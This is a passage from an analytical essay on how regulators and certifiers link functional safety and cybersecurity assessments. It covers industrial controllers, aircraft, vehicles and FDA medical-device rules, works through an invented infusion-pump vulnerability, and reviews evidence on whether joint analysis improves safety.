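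Even security certificates differ in what they cover. Panasonic's industrial business obtained one for IEC 62443-4-1 in July 2026, according to Hackett's *Panasonic Industry obtains IEC 62443-4-1 certification for industrial automation & control systems* (2026). The certificate covers how the company develops products, so a buyer can't infer a particular controller's security level (SL) from it. The IEC describes an international certification system, IECEE, with separate certificates for development processes, components and complete control systems. In August 2026 ISASecure introduced another certificate, for components in highly critical settings. Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026) presents it as a way for manufacturers to meet requirements of the US National Security Agency. Despite the "high-criticality"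 in its name, this security certificate does not mean that a component has a safety integrity level (SIL).

Some companies, including exida and several TÜV organisations, assess products against both the IEC 61508 safety series and the IEC 62443 security series. A manufacturer can therefore hire one company, provide much of the documentation once and have the safety and security assessors talk to each other. But the manufacturer usually still receives a separate attestation for each series. No established industrial scheme seems to issue a single certificate that depends on passing both.

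The difference matters when, for example, researchers find a flaw that lets an outsider disable a certified shutdown controller. The controller's security certificate may come under review, while its SIL certificate may stay valid because it never covered that attack. A buyer who checks only the SIL certificate would have no warning. With a joint certificate, the certification body would have to reconsider the whole certificate, though it would need a fast procedure to avoid suspending certificates for flaws that don't affect safety.

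### Approval of whole machines

Aircraft regulation comes closer to joint certification. A large aeroplane needs a type certificate, an authority's approval of its design, before it can enter ordinary service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aeroplanes require the manufacturer to analyse system failures. Since 2020 the rules have also required protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm the aeroplane's safety. The agency can refuse the certificate if the manufacturer fails to meet either requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration has imposed similar security conditions on individual aircraft models, and in 2024 it proposed a general rule.

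The safety and security analyses remain separate. Aircraft makers commonly follow DO-326A, an industry security standard with a European equivalent, alongside their safety assessment process. Safety engineers classify the severity of each failure, such as the loss of flight controls, and security engineers use these classifications to judge attacks that could cause the same failure. The authority sees both sets of results before approving the design.

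Cars are regulated similarly where type approval applies. Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and then approval of each vehicle type's cybersecurity. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024. To be approved, the complete vehicle must meet these rules as well as those for brakes, steering and many other subjects, so failing the cybersecurity rules can keep a mechanically sound car off the market. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own compliance with federal safety standards.

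The carmakers' functional safety standard, ISO 26262, requires companies to maintain effective communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity teams, but lets them choose separate methods. This requirement links safety and security more firmly than the "should" clauses in IEC 61508, though a company could meet it by holding regular meetings that change very little about the car.

For industrial machines, the EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazard. One legal requirement therefore covers both accidents and attacks, but a manufacturer can still analyse them separately, and for most machines no outside body approves the result. The manufacturer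 declares compliance, and authorities can act later if the machine does not comply.

The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, covers products with digital elements more generally. It requires secure design, vulnerability handling and support over the product's life. According to *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), the Act does not explicitly address how cyber threats interact with functional safety. The draft European standard prEN 50742 is meant to fill this gap for machinery. It sets out measures to protect safety data and control functions from corruption, and connects the approaches of IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. If the EU harmonises the final version, it could carry a legal weight in machinery that IEC 61508 has never had.

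| Regime | Force | Relation between safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it | Linked analyses, but most of the link is a recommendation |
| IEC 61511 | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it | Linked analyses, with a compulsory security assessment for those who claim compliance |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it | Linked analyses, with safety studies informing security targets |
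| IEC TR 63069 | Guidance | Linked analyses |
| IEC 62351 | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it | Security measures only |
| NERC CIP | Binding in the United States and, through provincial rules, much of Canada | Security rules, with a link to accidents through grid planning |
| EU network code | Binding | Security rules, with a link to accidents through crisis planning |
| Aircraft type certification | Binding | Linked analyses and a single decision |
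| Vehicle type approval | Binding where authorities apply it | Linked analyses and a single decision on the complete vehicle |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Shared requirements, usually with a manufacturer's declaration |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly binding from December 2027 | Security rules only |

None of these regimes requires a full merged analysis of safety and security, although a company could use one to meet many of them. Aircraft and vehicles get a single decision on both because an authority approves the complete machine and knows how it will be used. An industrial certifier often sees only a controller, which might later run a chemical reactor or a car wash. The certifier can check how the controller fails and how well it resists intruders, but can't know what an intruder could do with it. At many plants, the owner's managers are the first people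 who can compare the safety and security assessments of the complete system.

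## What do the rules for medical devices require?

For most networked medical devices, an outside reviewer compares the safety and security assessments before the first sale. In the United States, the reviewer is the FDA, which can reject a device on either ground. In the European Union, independent bodies do a similar job for higher-risk devices. Both systems expect the manufacturer to manage safety and security risks through two connected processes.

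### Section 524B

Section 524B of the U.S. Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, took effect in March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which can connect to the internet, have features that could be vulnerable to attack, and contain software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised.

The FDA holds that any device someone could connect to the internet meets the second condition, even if the manufacturer never intended the connection. Its examples include devices with Bluetooth or a USB port, so an infusion pump that a technician plugs into a laptop once a year is a cyber device.

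A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device has three main duties:

- It must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including how it will disclose them.
- It must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must supply patches. Known unacceptable vulnerabilities need patches on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks need them as soon as possible.
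- It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

The "related systems" include the manufacturer's update servers and the device's connections to hospital networks, so a pump maker can't meet the second duty by securing only the pump.

The duties apply to all the main routes to the US market. On the most common route, called 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, usually need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

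Devices already on sale in March 2023 come under section 524B only when a manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. The change doesn't have to involve software. A manufacturer that switches to a new sterilisation method, for example, can submit less paperwork but must still provide the plan and the software list. *From Vulnerability to Violation*, a 2025 commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that some old devices can't be patched. The law makes no exception for them, so their manufacturers may have to redesign them before another application can succeed.

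A manufacturer that ignores section 524B risks losing access to the market. The FDA gave companies a grace period until October 2023, after which it could refuse to accept an application solely because it lacked the required information. It can also reject a complete application if the device's security is inadequate. Failing to maintain the required processes or supply patches is a prohibited act under the wider statute, so the FDA can also act after a device is on sale.

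Companies that sell to the government also risk liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements made to obtain federal money. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes a settlement by Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, after a whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored vulnerabilities in its products. That case relied on the FDA's older quality rules, and the firm expects section 524B to give prosecutors a clearer basis for similar cases.

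### Law and advice

The FDA's current guidance dates from 3 February 2026, the day after a new quality management regulation took effect. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the revision mainly aligned the guidance with that regulation. The regulation is binding and incorporates ISO 13485, an international quality standard that requires documented risk management. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

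| Subject | Section 524B requires | The guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Processes that provide reasonable assurance of security | A threat model, separate safety and security risk assessments, and penetration tests |
| Vulnerabilities found after sale | A plan to monitor and address them | Named staff, information sources, periodic tests and a timeline for patches |
| Patches | A regular cycle, and faster action on critical vulnerabilities | Records of the share of vulnerabilities patched and the time taken |
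| Software components | A list of them | The level of support for each component and the date it ends |

The guidance also covers more devices than the law does, including some that have software but no network connection.

Section 524B doesn't mention separate risk assessments. A manufacturer could therefore submit one analysis of both faults and attacks and argue that it meets the law, but the manufacturer would have to persuade a reviewer whose guidance recommends two separate analyses.

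### Why the FDA recommends two assessments

The FDA treats cybersecurity as part of device safety but wants security risks assessed separately from safety risks. A safety assessment under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the safety risks of medical devices, combines the probability of harm with its severity. According to the FDA, nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from historical data or models, so the security assessment rates exploitability instead.

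The FDA also expects a vulnerability that a penetration tester has managed to exploit to become easier for attackers to exploit over the device's life. It therefore advises manufacturers to consider the device's whole life when they decide which risks to accept.

A software bug can be acceptable in a safety assessment and unacceptable in a security assessment. In a hypothetical example, an unusual message makes a bedside monitor restart about once in 100,000 hours of use. A hospital with 200 monitors would see one restart roughly every three weeks, and a nurse could watch that patient until the screen came back. An attacker who found the message could send it to all 200 monitors at once, and keep sending it. The FDA cites simultaneous restarts as an example of harm to multiple patients, because a hospital may not have enough staff to watch everyone. It asks manufacturers to submit a separate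 description of how their devices would withstand such an attack.

A protection against faults may be useless against attackers. Many devices calculate a short check value from each message's contents and send it with the message, so that the receiver can detect damage from electrical noise. An attacker who alters the message can calculate a new check value. The FDA accepts check values as protection against noise but tells manufacturers not to rely on them for security. A pump's safety file could correctly record that the pump detects corrupted commands, while its security file recorded that anyone on the network could forge one.

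For these reasons, the FDA wants manufacturers to connect the two assessments. Manufacturers should submit their method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment and make sure that a control for one kind of risk doesn't create a risk of the other kind.

### TIR57 and SW96

The FDA refers manufacturers to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) for details of this connection. AAMI's *Principles for medical device security* (2016), known as TIR57, gives guidance on managing security risks alongside the ISO 14971 safety process. It describes how a security finding can reveal a new cause of patient harm and how a safety measure can give an attacker a new way in.

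AAMI's *Standard for medical device security* (2023), known as SW96, turns this kind of guidance into requirements. It covers the whole life of the device, whereas TIR57 deals mainly with design. AAMI intends manufacturers to use SW96 with TIR57 and TIR97, a companion report on managing security risks after production.

SW96 is voluntary, but the FDA has recognised it as a consensus standard (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2023), so manufacturers can cite it as evidence in an application. The FDA also says that a report of the kind described in TIR57 and SW96 should be enough for the security risk management part of the application. A company that follows both documents therefore has a good idea of what the reviewer will expect, though its device may still fail the review.

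### One password, from threat model to patch

An invented example shows how the process works. A company is developing an infusion pump that connects to the hospital network. During design, a penetration tester finds that the pump's maintenance service accepts the same built-in password on every unit. Anyone who knows the password can change both the delivery rate and the maximum rate the limiter allows.

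To build the threat model, the security team maps the pump's connections and asks who could use the password and from where. The FDA suggests assuming that an adversary already controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages. This is stricter than IEC TR 63069, which lets safety engineers assume that the "security environment" is effective. The team also considers the pump's whole life, including disposal. Someone could buy a discarded pump, extract the password and use it on every pump still in service, so the team records a danger to many patients at once.

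The team rates how exploitable the vulnerability is with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale. CVSS comes from office computing, so *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019) adds questions suited to hospitals. MITRE developed the rubric under contract to the FDA, which has since qualified it as a tool for device development.

One question is whether an attacker can reach the vulnerability over a network. The analyst must ignore firewalls at this stage, and must choose the worst case if the answer is unknown. Here the answer is yes. The attack is also easy, needs no account of the attacker's own and doesn't depend on anyone else's actions. CVSS version 3.0 assigns a number to each answer and multiplies them:

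$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.9$$

This is the highest possible exploitability score. CVSS adds 5.2 points because the intruder can change the pump's settings and stop it, which brings the total to 9.1 out of 10.

The same password in a networked thermometer could also score 9.1, since CVSS measures the effect on the computer and its data, not on the patient. Coley and Chase's rubric therefore marks certain answers as a "Potential Impact to Patient Safety", meaning that the vulnerability may need a safety hazard analysis. Coley and Chase also advise against leaving the scoring to one person, and recommend a group that together understands security, the device's engineering, the effect on patients, clinical work and hospital computing.

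**Transfer to the safety file.** The ISO 14971 file already lists "pump delivers too much drug" as a hazardous situation, with a controller fault as one cause. The safety team adds the password as another cause. It then rates the severity, which is the same whether a fault or an intruder causes the overdose. The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use gives an example scale of five grades, from "negligible" for temporary discomfort to "catastrophic" for death. An overdose of a strong painkiller can kill, so the team chooses "catastrophic".

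To combine this grade with the exploitability score, the FDA suggests placing the vulnerability on a grid, with exploitability on one axis and severity on the other. It also accepts the conventional practice of using a probability instead of an exploitability score, either a reasonable worst-case estimate or a value of one. The manufacturer must then classify the risk as either controlled or uncontrolled, and the risk from the shared password is clearly uncontrolled.

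A manufacturer using the grid doesn't have to invent an attack rate, but somebody still has to draw the line between controlled and uncontrolled risk. The FDA offers a sample grid and leaves each manufacturer to set up its own process, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same vulnerability unless the reviewer objects.

**Control.** The company replaces the shared password with a separate credential for each pump. It also requires someone to press a button on the pump before the maintenance service can change any settings. The FDA recommends this kind of physical confirmation for operations that could cause harm.

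The company must also create the credentials carefully. The FDA advises against calculating keys from serial numbers alone, because patients or recall notices may reveal these numbers. It also recommends designs in which breaking into one device doesn't reveal the keys of others. The master-key scheme for opening implants in an emergency would not meet this recommendation.

The safety team then looks for new hazards. A nurse can still change the rate at the bedside without the maintenance credential, so the control shouldn't delay treatment. But a technician may no longer be able to correct a faulty setting from another building, and the team adds the resulting delay to the safety file. The team may also propose a fixed mechanical limit on the rate to make a successful attack less harmful. A security team working alone might not have thought of changing the pump's mechanics.

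Ordinary software tests can show that the new login works. The FDA also recommends sending the pump malformed messages, searching its software for built-in passwords, and trying to combine several small weaknesses into one attack. This last test makes up for a limitation of the scoring, because Coley and Chase tell analysts to score each vulnerability separately.

Another penetration test follows. The test report should cover the scope, duration, methods and findings, and how independent the testers were of the developers. If an outside firm did the test, the FDA wants to see that firm's original report. The safety engineers also check that the pump still delivers the right dose.

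**Residual risk.** An attacker now needs the credential for a particular pump and has to wait for someone to press the button. The team could argue that the attacker must be standing at the pump, which would lower the score further. But an intruder on the network might wait until a technician pressed the button for a legitimate reason, so the team keeps the worst-case answer:

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.27 \times 0.62 \approx 0.9$$

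The exploitability score has fallen from 3.9 to 0.9, but the worst outcome is still death unless the company fits the mechanical ceiling. The company decides that the risk is acceptable and records its reasons. If it relies on the hospital to store the credentials safely, it must explain this in the instructions and make sure hospital staff can do it.

The application includes an update plan that names the people who will watch for new vulnerabilities and describes how patches will reach the pumps. The company can't treat the score of 0.9 as permanent, because someone may find a way around the button.

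### When the score changes after sale

Suppose that two years later a researcher publishes a way to imitate the button press over the network. The company scores the vulnerability again and decides that the risk is uncontrolled. It must normally report its correction of the pumps to the FDA. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, however, the agency doesn't intend to enforce this reporting duty if the company meets four conditions:

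- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the vulnerability.
- It warns customers within 30 days, with any temporary protection they can use and a plan for a permanent fix.
- It validates and distributes the fix within 60 days.
- It belongs to an organisation through which manufacturers share information about vulnerabilities, and it shares its customer notices there.

This arrangement rewards speed and openness, although 60 days may be too short for a difficult change. In the earlier example of patching safety software, revalidation took three months. A company in that position could still use a temporary measure, such as telling hospitals to disconnect the pump from the network. In one of the FDA's examples, disconnection controls the risk, but the manufacturer decides it isn't a workable long-term solution and issues a patch within the 60 days. The FDA typically doesn't need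 to review routine security patches before release, so the manufacturer's own validation is the main delay.

In another FDA example, an implant such as a pacemaker or defibrillator has a built-in password. The flaw is only moderately exploitable, but someone who reprogrammed the implant could kill the patient, so the manufacturer classes the risk as uncontrolled and issues an emergency patch. The FDA also describes two devices with an unused communication port left open. The risk is controlled in the device whose design prevents anyone from installing unauthorised software remotely, and uncontrolled in the one without that protection. A security scan might report the same open port on both devices, so the manufacturer needs to know what an intruder could do through it.

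### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, includes security among its general safety and performance requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management "including information security". They must also set minimum requirements for the computers and networks the device needs, including protection against unauthorised access. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts devices covered by this regulation, so manufacturers don't face a second set of EU product security rules.

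*Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), from the Medical Device Coordination Group of member state representatives, explains how to meet the requirements. It was revised in 2020 and, like the FDA's guidance, isn't binding. It warns that security can harm patients if it is too weak or too restrictive, for example by hindering emergency access to a heart implant. It therefore calls for the risk assessment to cover security issues even where the regulation mentions only safety.

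In Europe too, manufacturers have to distinguish safety risk management from security risk management, according to *Cybersecurity for medical devices*, a summary by the digital security industry association Eurosmart. MDCG's guidance has an annex on how the two relate. It also advises manufacturers against relying on the hospital's security controls, though they may state what they expect of its network.

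Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest risk class declare their own compliance. For higher classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices. MedTech Dive reported that the regulation moved many devices into classes that require this review. For the riskiest devices, the notified body examines each device's technical documentation. For many devices in the middle classes, it audits the company's quality system and examines only a sample of the documentation, so it may never look closely at the security of a particular pump.

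The notified body assesses safety and security requirements together, so its certificate comes close to joint certification. The body can refuse or withdraw the certificate for failures in either. But Europe has many notified bodies, and they may interpret the security requirements differently. Medtech Insight's *Avoiding MDR Pitfalls On Cybersecurity* discusses an alleged disagreement between a manufacturer and a notified body over whether the manufacturer had to show that its product was secure at all. In the United States, a single agency makes the decision and publishes detailed advice on the evidence it expects.

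### A single decision based on linked analyses

The FDA's guidance includes an example of how a security weakness can decide a safety question. A company applies to sell alarm software for a central nursing station. The software lacks the encryption needed to protect it against a recently discovered threat, so the FDA asks for more data. If the data are inadequate, the agency would probably find that the software isn't substantially equivalent to its predicate, and the company couldn't sell it. This could happen even if the alarm worked perfectly in every ordinary test, because nurses depend on accurate alarms and an attacker could make them inaccurate.

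Among the regimes for power grids, industrial plants and medical devices, the FDA's process is the closest precedent for basing a single decision on linked safety and security analyses. Aircraft and vehicle approvals have a similar structure. The FDA's process is an especially useful model because its published guidance covers each stage of handling a vulnerability, from the threat model through the safety assessment to the patch, and the agency considers the patching plan before it allows the device on the market.

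The process depends on the device having a bounded intended use. The pump's manufacturer can list what the pump does, which patients will use it and what happens if it delivers too much or too little. The safety team can rate the severity of the password vulnerability because it knows the worst result is an overdose. The FDA asks for a security analysis of every function whose compromise could affect safety or effectiveness, which is feasible for a pump with a few dozen functions. If a product had no fixed list of uses, the security team could still find vulnerabilities, but the safety team often couldn't tell how much harm each could do.

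The process also depends on the regulator's power to refuse authorisation. Without it, a manufacturer could keep the two assessments apart, or set its own criteria low enough to call every risk controlled. The FDA can ask for more evidence, and the company has a strong reason to supply it because it can't legally sell the device until it is authorised. A voluntary scheme with the same forms and scores would have much less influence over a company in a hurry to sell.

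Even with that power, the FDA considers only part of what security professionals work on when it decides whether to approve a device. The agency generally doesn't count the loss of confidential health records as a direct effect on safety and effectiveness, and leaves it mainly to privacy law. A device can therefore pass the FDA's review with weaknesses that could expose those records. The agency does expect manufacturers to protect information that could help someone harm a patient, such as the pump's credentials.

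## Does linking safety and security work make systems safer?

Linking safety and security work probably makes systems safer, but the evidence is weaker than the number of standards and methods would suggest. Supporters claim that joint work finds problems that separate teams miss, produces better designs, and reduces harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a team may find a problem and leave it in the product, and a better design prevents no injuries if nobody would have attacked the old one. The most direct tests address the first claim, and they mostly compare one joint method with another, not with two competent teams working separately.

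### Finding more problems

In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018), Torkildson, Li and colleagues tried three joint methods on the Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. They first used FMVEA, the table of failures and attacks, then STPA with its security extension, STPA-Sec. The last method was CHASSIS, in which analysts draw how people should use a system and then how each use could go wrong through accident or malice.

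| Method | Hours | Example of what it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | 55 | The boat loses its communication link |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | 82 | Someone sets a route before the dock, busy with other ships, has given permission |
| CHASSIS | 82.5 | An operator skips the safety and security procedures, and delays make commands take effect too late |

These hours do not include another 23 hours spent identifying mitigations. FMVEA was the quickest method, but the team concluded that the other two could reveal more hazards. That is plausible because FMVEA examines devices one at a time. However, the FMVEA table covered only the boat's main computer, and the team knew the boat better by the time it tried the other methods. Torkildson and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are hard to compare directly because they start from different information.

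The follow-up, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), addressed the order of the safety and security analyses. STPA-Sec normally looks for attacks after the safety analysis has identified dangerous commands. The team added a data-flow diagram, an ordinary security tool that maps where information travels, and found five threats that STPA-Sec alone had missed, most involving unencrypted links. Four other security techniques each added two threats or fewer.

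When the team did the security analysis first, it found more links that needed encryption, and it concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks. But it had also added the diagram and had already analysed the same boat, so the change in order may not explain the result. The five extra threats are more informative, and they support Johnson and colleagues' objection that merged methods adapted from safety work leave out much of what security engineers know.

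Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl (2018), in *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, evaluated CHASSIS, a method for analysing safety and security jointly, at two small-to-medium-sized suppliers to the air traffic industry. The results suggested that it was easy to use and that people could reuse techniques and knowledge across safety and security. However, the sample was small, and the evaluators had proposed the method themselves.

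A controlled experiment would be more convincing. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA, but only for safety. Researchers could randomly assign similar teams to merged, linked or separate analysis and give every team the same design, planted with faults and vulnerabilities. If all teams had equal time, the share of planted problems each found would show which arrangement worked best.

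Most methods for joint safety and security work have had little testing. Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos (2020), in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, reviewed 68 methods from about 20 years of research and found that few of the papers reported any validation. They called for comparable tests of whether the methods are correct, complete and effective. They also found that 49 of the 68 methods did not address conflicts between safety and security, although handling these conflicts is one of the main reasons for joint work.

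Of the 68 methods, 37 link separate analyses and 31 merge them. The survey reports that merging reduces developers' understanding of the system and leads to an incomplete analysis, while linking gives more rigorous results. The criticism of merging closely matches a passage that Torkildson and colleagues quote from a 1999 paper by Eames and Moffett, which begins "We believe". It is an informed opinion that later authors have repeated, not an experimental result. The survey also says that merged methods tend to generate fewer conflicts, which may not be an advantage, because Eames and Moffett warned that merging might hide conflicts.

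Malm, Berger and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, a report by the Finnish research centre VTT, that the two fields especially need to cooperate when identifying risks and when deciding how to treat them. Each team could then estimate its own risks between those two steps, as in linked analyses. The project included machinery makers such as Sandvik and Ponsse, but the report compares procedures and doesn't measure how well they work.

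### Better designs

Finding more problems improves a product only if somebody changes the design. US medical devices look like a good place to check for this, because section 524B imposed security duties on new applications from March 2023. But a simple comparison of vulnerabilities before and after that date could mislead. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in an average device and d the fraction that somebody finds and makes public. The number of reports per device is then

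$$R = N d$$

Suppose older devices had 10 vulnerabilities each and outsiders reported 20% of them, or 2 per device. Suppose newer devices have 6 each, and manufacturers and outsiders together report 50%, or 3 per device. Reports per device have risen by half, although each device has 40% fewer vulnerabilities. These figures are invented, but the law is likely to increase the share of vulnerabilities reported because it requires manufacturers to look for them and plan how to disclose them.

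Recalls are ambiguous because a company that watches its devices more closely will probably correct more of them. A rise in rejected applications could mean the FDA had become stricter, and a later fall could mean companies had learned what to write. Older devices that the law doesn't yet cover would also make the comparison less clear.

Even a real improvement would not prove that linking the safety and security assessments had caused it, because section 524B doesn't require the link. A security team working alone might have added the same passwords and patches. A better test would give penetration testers the same number of days with pumps from companies that link the assessments closely and pumps from companies that barely do. The testers could count how many pumps in each group they could get to deliver a wrong dose. The test would still need to allow for the possibility that well-run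 companies are more likely to link the assessments.

### Certified controllers with basic flaws

Security certificates provide some evidence about design because an outside body has examined the product. They don't show whether combining safety and security work helps, but a joint certificate would probably rely on similar evaluations and could share their weaknesses.

*OT ICEFALL*, by the security company Forescout, describes 56 vulnerabilities in industrial products from ten manufacturers, which the company announced in 2022. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) reports that the researchers examined 45 product families common among Forescout's customers. Every family had at least one trivial vulnerability, such as a password built into the software or a protocol with no login, although 74% of the families held at least one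 security certificate.

The 74% figure combines four schemes: two ISASecure schemes that use IEC 62443, a French scheme derived from Common Criteria, and Achilles, which checks whether a controller survives malformed messages. Tofino Security's *Honeywell Leads ICS and SCADA World with ISASecure Certifications* (2011) had already pointed out that this kind of test won't find built-in passwords. An Achilles evaluator can therefore correctly pass a controller that has one, although the buyer may expect more from a security certificate.

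Every product family had a flaw, whether or not it was certified. Certification therefore didn't guarantee that a product was free of basic weaknesses, but certified products could still have had fewer or milder ones, and the 74% figure doesn't show whether they did. Forescout also sells network monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in showing that owners can't rely on the products themselves.

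One of the affected products, Honeywell's Safety Manager, is a safety system of the same class as the shutdown system in the valve example. It was the first product to earn ISASecure's certificate for embedded devices. Tofino Security praised the scheme for checking how products manage passwords and whether developers had modelled threats. Forescout's list, published about a decade later, includes built-in credentials in Safety Manager. Honeywell may have changed the software since then, and the certificate was for the lowest level, so the original evaluators may not have overlooked the credentials. Even so, a plant owner who trusted the certificate could have been badly surprised.

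Forescout's main explanation is that many evaluators check whether a security feature exists without trying to defeat it. Suppose an engineer's laptop asks for a password before it reprograms a controller. The evaluator enters a wrong password, sees it rejected, and records that the product has a login. But if only the laptop checks the password, an attacker can reprogram the controller by sending it commands directly.

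To discover this, the evaluator has to figure out how the manufacturer's private protocol works. Forescout's researchers needed between one day and two weeks for a single protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several. Forescout says evaluators typically spend between a few days and two weeks on functional tests of all relevant interfaces. Some evaluations also leave out the functions that engineers use to reprogram the equipment, which are among the most useful to an attacker.

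A higher security level (SL) may not help much. A login requirement that a product meets at SL 1 can also count towards SL 4, and Forescout doubts that evaluators examine it again more strictly. The levels are also vaguely defined. Forescout asks whether a teenager who is good at hacking contests and has free software and a few spare weeks would count as a level 3 or level 4 attacker.

ISASecure's component scheme also includes a vulnerability scan, according to INCIBE-CERT's *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*. Scans work best on flaws already catalogued. Forescout says that until recently, many weaknesses of this kind did not receive a catalogue number because people assumed everyone knew industrial protocols were insecure.

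Certifiers mostly answer such criticism by pointing out that certificates differ. ISASecure's *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443 Certification Pathways*, an account of a May 2026 webinar, defends certification in general and does not reply to Forescout. According to its panellists, ISASecure evaluates every applicable requirement for the chosen level, while the international IECEE system lets customers exclude some, and private certifiers use their own methods. They also stressed that a certificate describes a product at one point in time. These warnings about scope and age are sensible, but they don't answer the complaint that evaluators test too shallowly.

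Some manufacturers rejected individual findings, and some argued that an insecure option kept for compatibility with older equipment was not a vulnerability. Wetzels and colleagues changed their minds in fewer than five cases and failed to reach agreement in more than ten. In Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities*, Ron Fabela of the security company SynSaber asked whether listing engineering decisions as vulnerabilities helps owners who will mostly be unable to patch them. Forescout credits standards with major improvements in risk management and network design, but sees less progress in individual products.

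Certified products outside industrial control have had serious flaws too. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5,000 current and archived Common Criteria certificates. They note that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities, including ones that expose secret keys, in products certified at high levels. But they also found that products meeting certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, so some parts of certification may be worthwhile. This is a correlation, and the companies that chose those requirements may have been more careful anyway. In addition, about one in ten of the automatic matches between certified products and catalogue entries was wrong.

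### Less harm

It is even harder to measure whether linked work prevents injuries, because attacks with physical effects are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that such an attack hits 1 plant in 1,000 each year and that linking the analyses halves the risk. Researchers who followed 1,000 plants with separate analyses and 1,000 with linked ones for ten years would expect about 10 attacks in the first group and 5 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally safe groups about a quarter of the time.

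Individual incidents suggest how cooperation could help. When the Saudi refinery first shut down in June 2017, the manufacturer's engineers diagnosed a mechanical failure. If a security specialist had also examined the controller, the refinery might have found the intruders two months earlier. This supports joint investigation after a failure more than joint analysis during design. It also relies on hindsight, since security specialists would find no intruder after most mechanical failures, and those investigations would also cost money.

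### Time, people and paperwork

The boat took between 55 and 82.5 hours per method, and the STPA analysis covered only four control actions. STPA analysts may have to consider every combination of conditions in which a command could be dangerous. If there are n conditions and each can take k values, the number of combinations for each command is

$$C = k^n$$

Five conditions with three possible values each produce 243 combinations, and ten produce 59,049. Software could do much of the listing, but Kavallieratos and colleagues found that 41 of the 68 methods they reviewed had no supporting tool.

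Outside evaluation adds to the cost. A Common Criteria certificate can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues. Many certificates apply only to a particular version or a limited period, so the manufacturer may have to pay again after a change. Forescout suspects this is why some manufacturers seek only the lowest level and others claim to follow a standard without obtaining a certificate. Malm and colleagues also expect companies to face a lot of work, though they think demonstrating security could win customers.

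Joint work also needs people who understand both fields, or can at least explain their own to someone from the other. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues report in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that industry still has not integrated the two fields, with separate standards and often separate teams and authorities. Safety and security engineers in such companies get little practice working together. This matters most for methods that rely on judgement, such as CHASSIS, because a different group of experts might reach different results.

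Training may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Meland and colleagues had students and experts analyse security with a bow-tie diagram, a safety tool that shows the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. The students found most of the threats the experts found, and some others, but they concentrated on prevention, while the experts gave more attention to handling an incident after it happened. Evaluators may be scarcer than analysts. INCIBE-CERT counted only three laboratories worldwide that could certify components under ISASecure's scheme.

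When experts are scarce and a sale depends on a certificate, companies may be tempted to produce the certification documents without doing much analysis. *SoK* (2026), a study of failures in Common Criteria evaluations, notes, for example, that certification determines which products the United States can buy for national security systems. Even a certificate based on honest analysis can depend on unrealistic assumptions. Janovsky and colleagues cite a study of a certified version of Windows whose evaluation assumed that users were well managed and had no hostile intent.

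Linked analyses could just as easily become paperwork, with regular meetings that change nothing in the product. A reviewer could guard against this by asking for a security finding that overturned a safety claim, and for the design change that followed. If a company with a complex product can't give an example, it has probably linked its safety and security documents without coordinating the work itself. Forescout proposes a stricter rule, that a product should fail certification if an insecure feature lets an attacker bypass the protections the evaluator has just approved.

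## How do failures of AI models differ from failures of embedded controllers?

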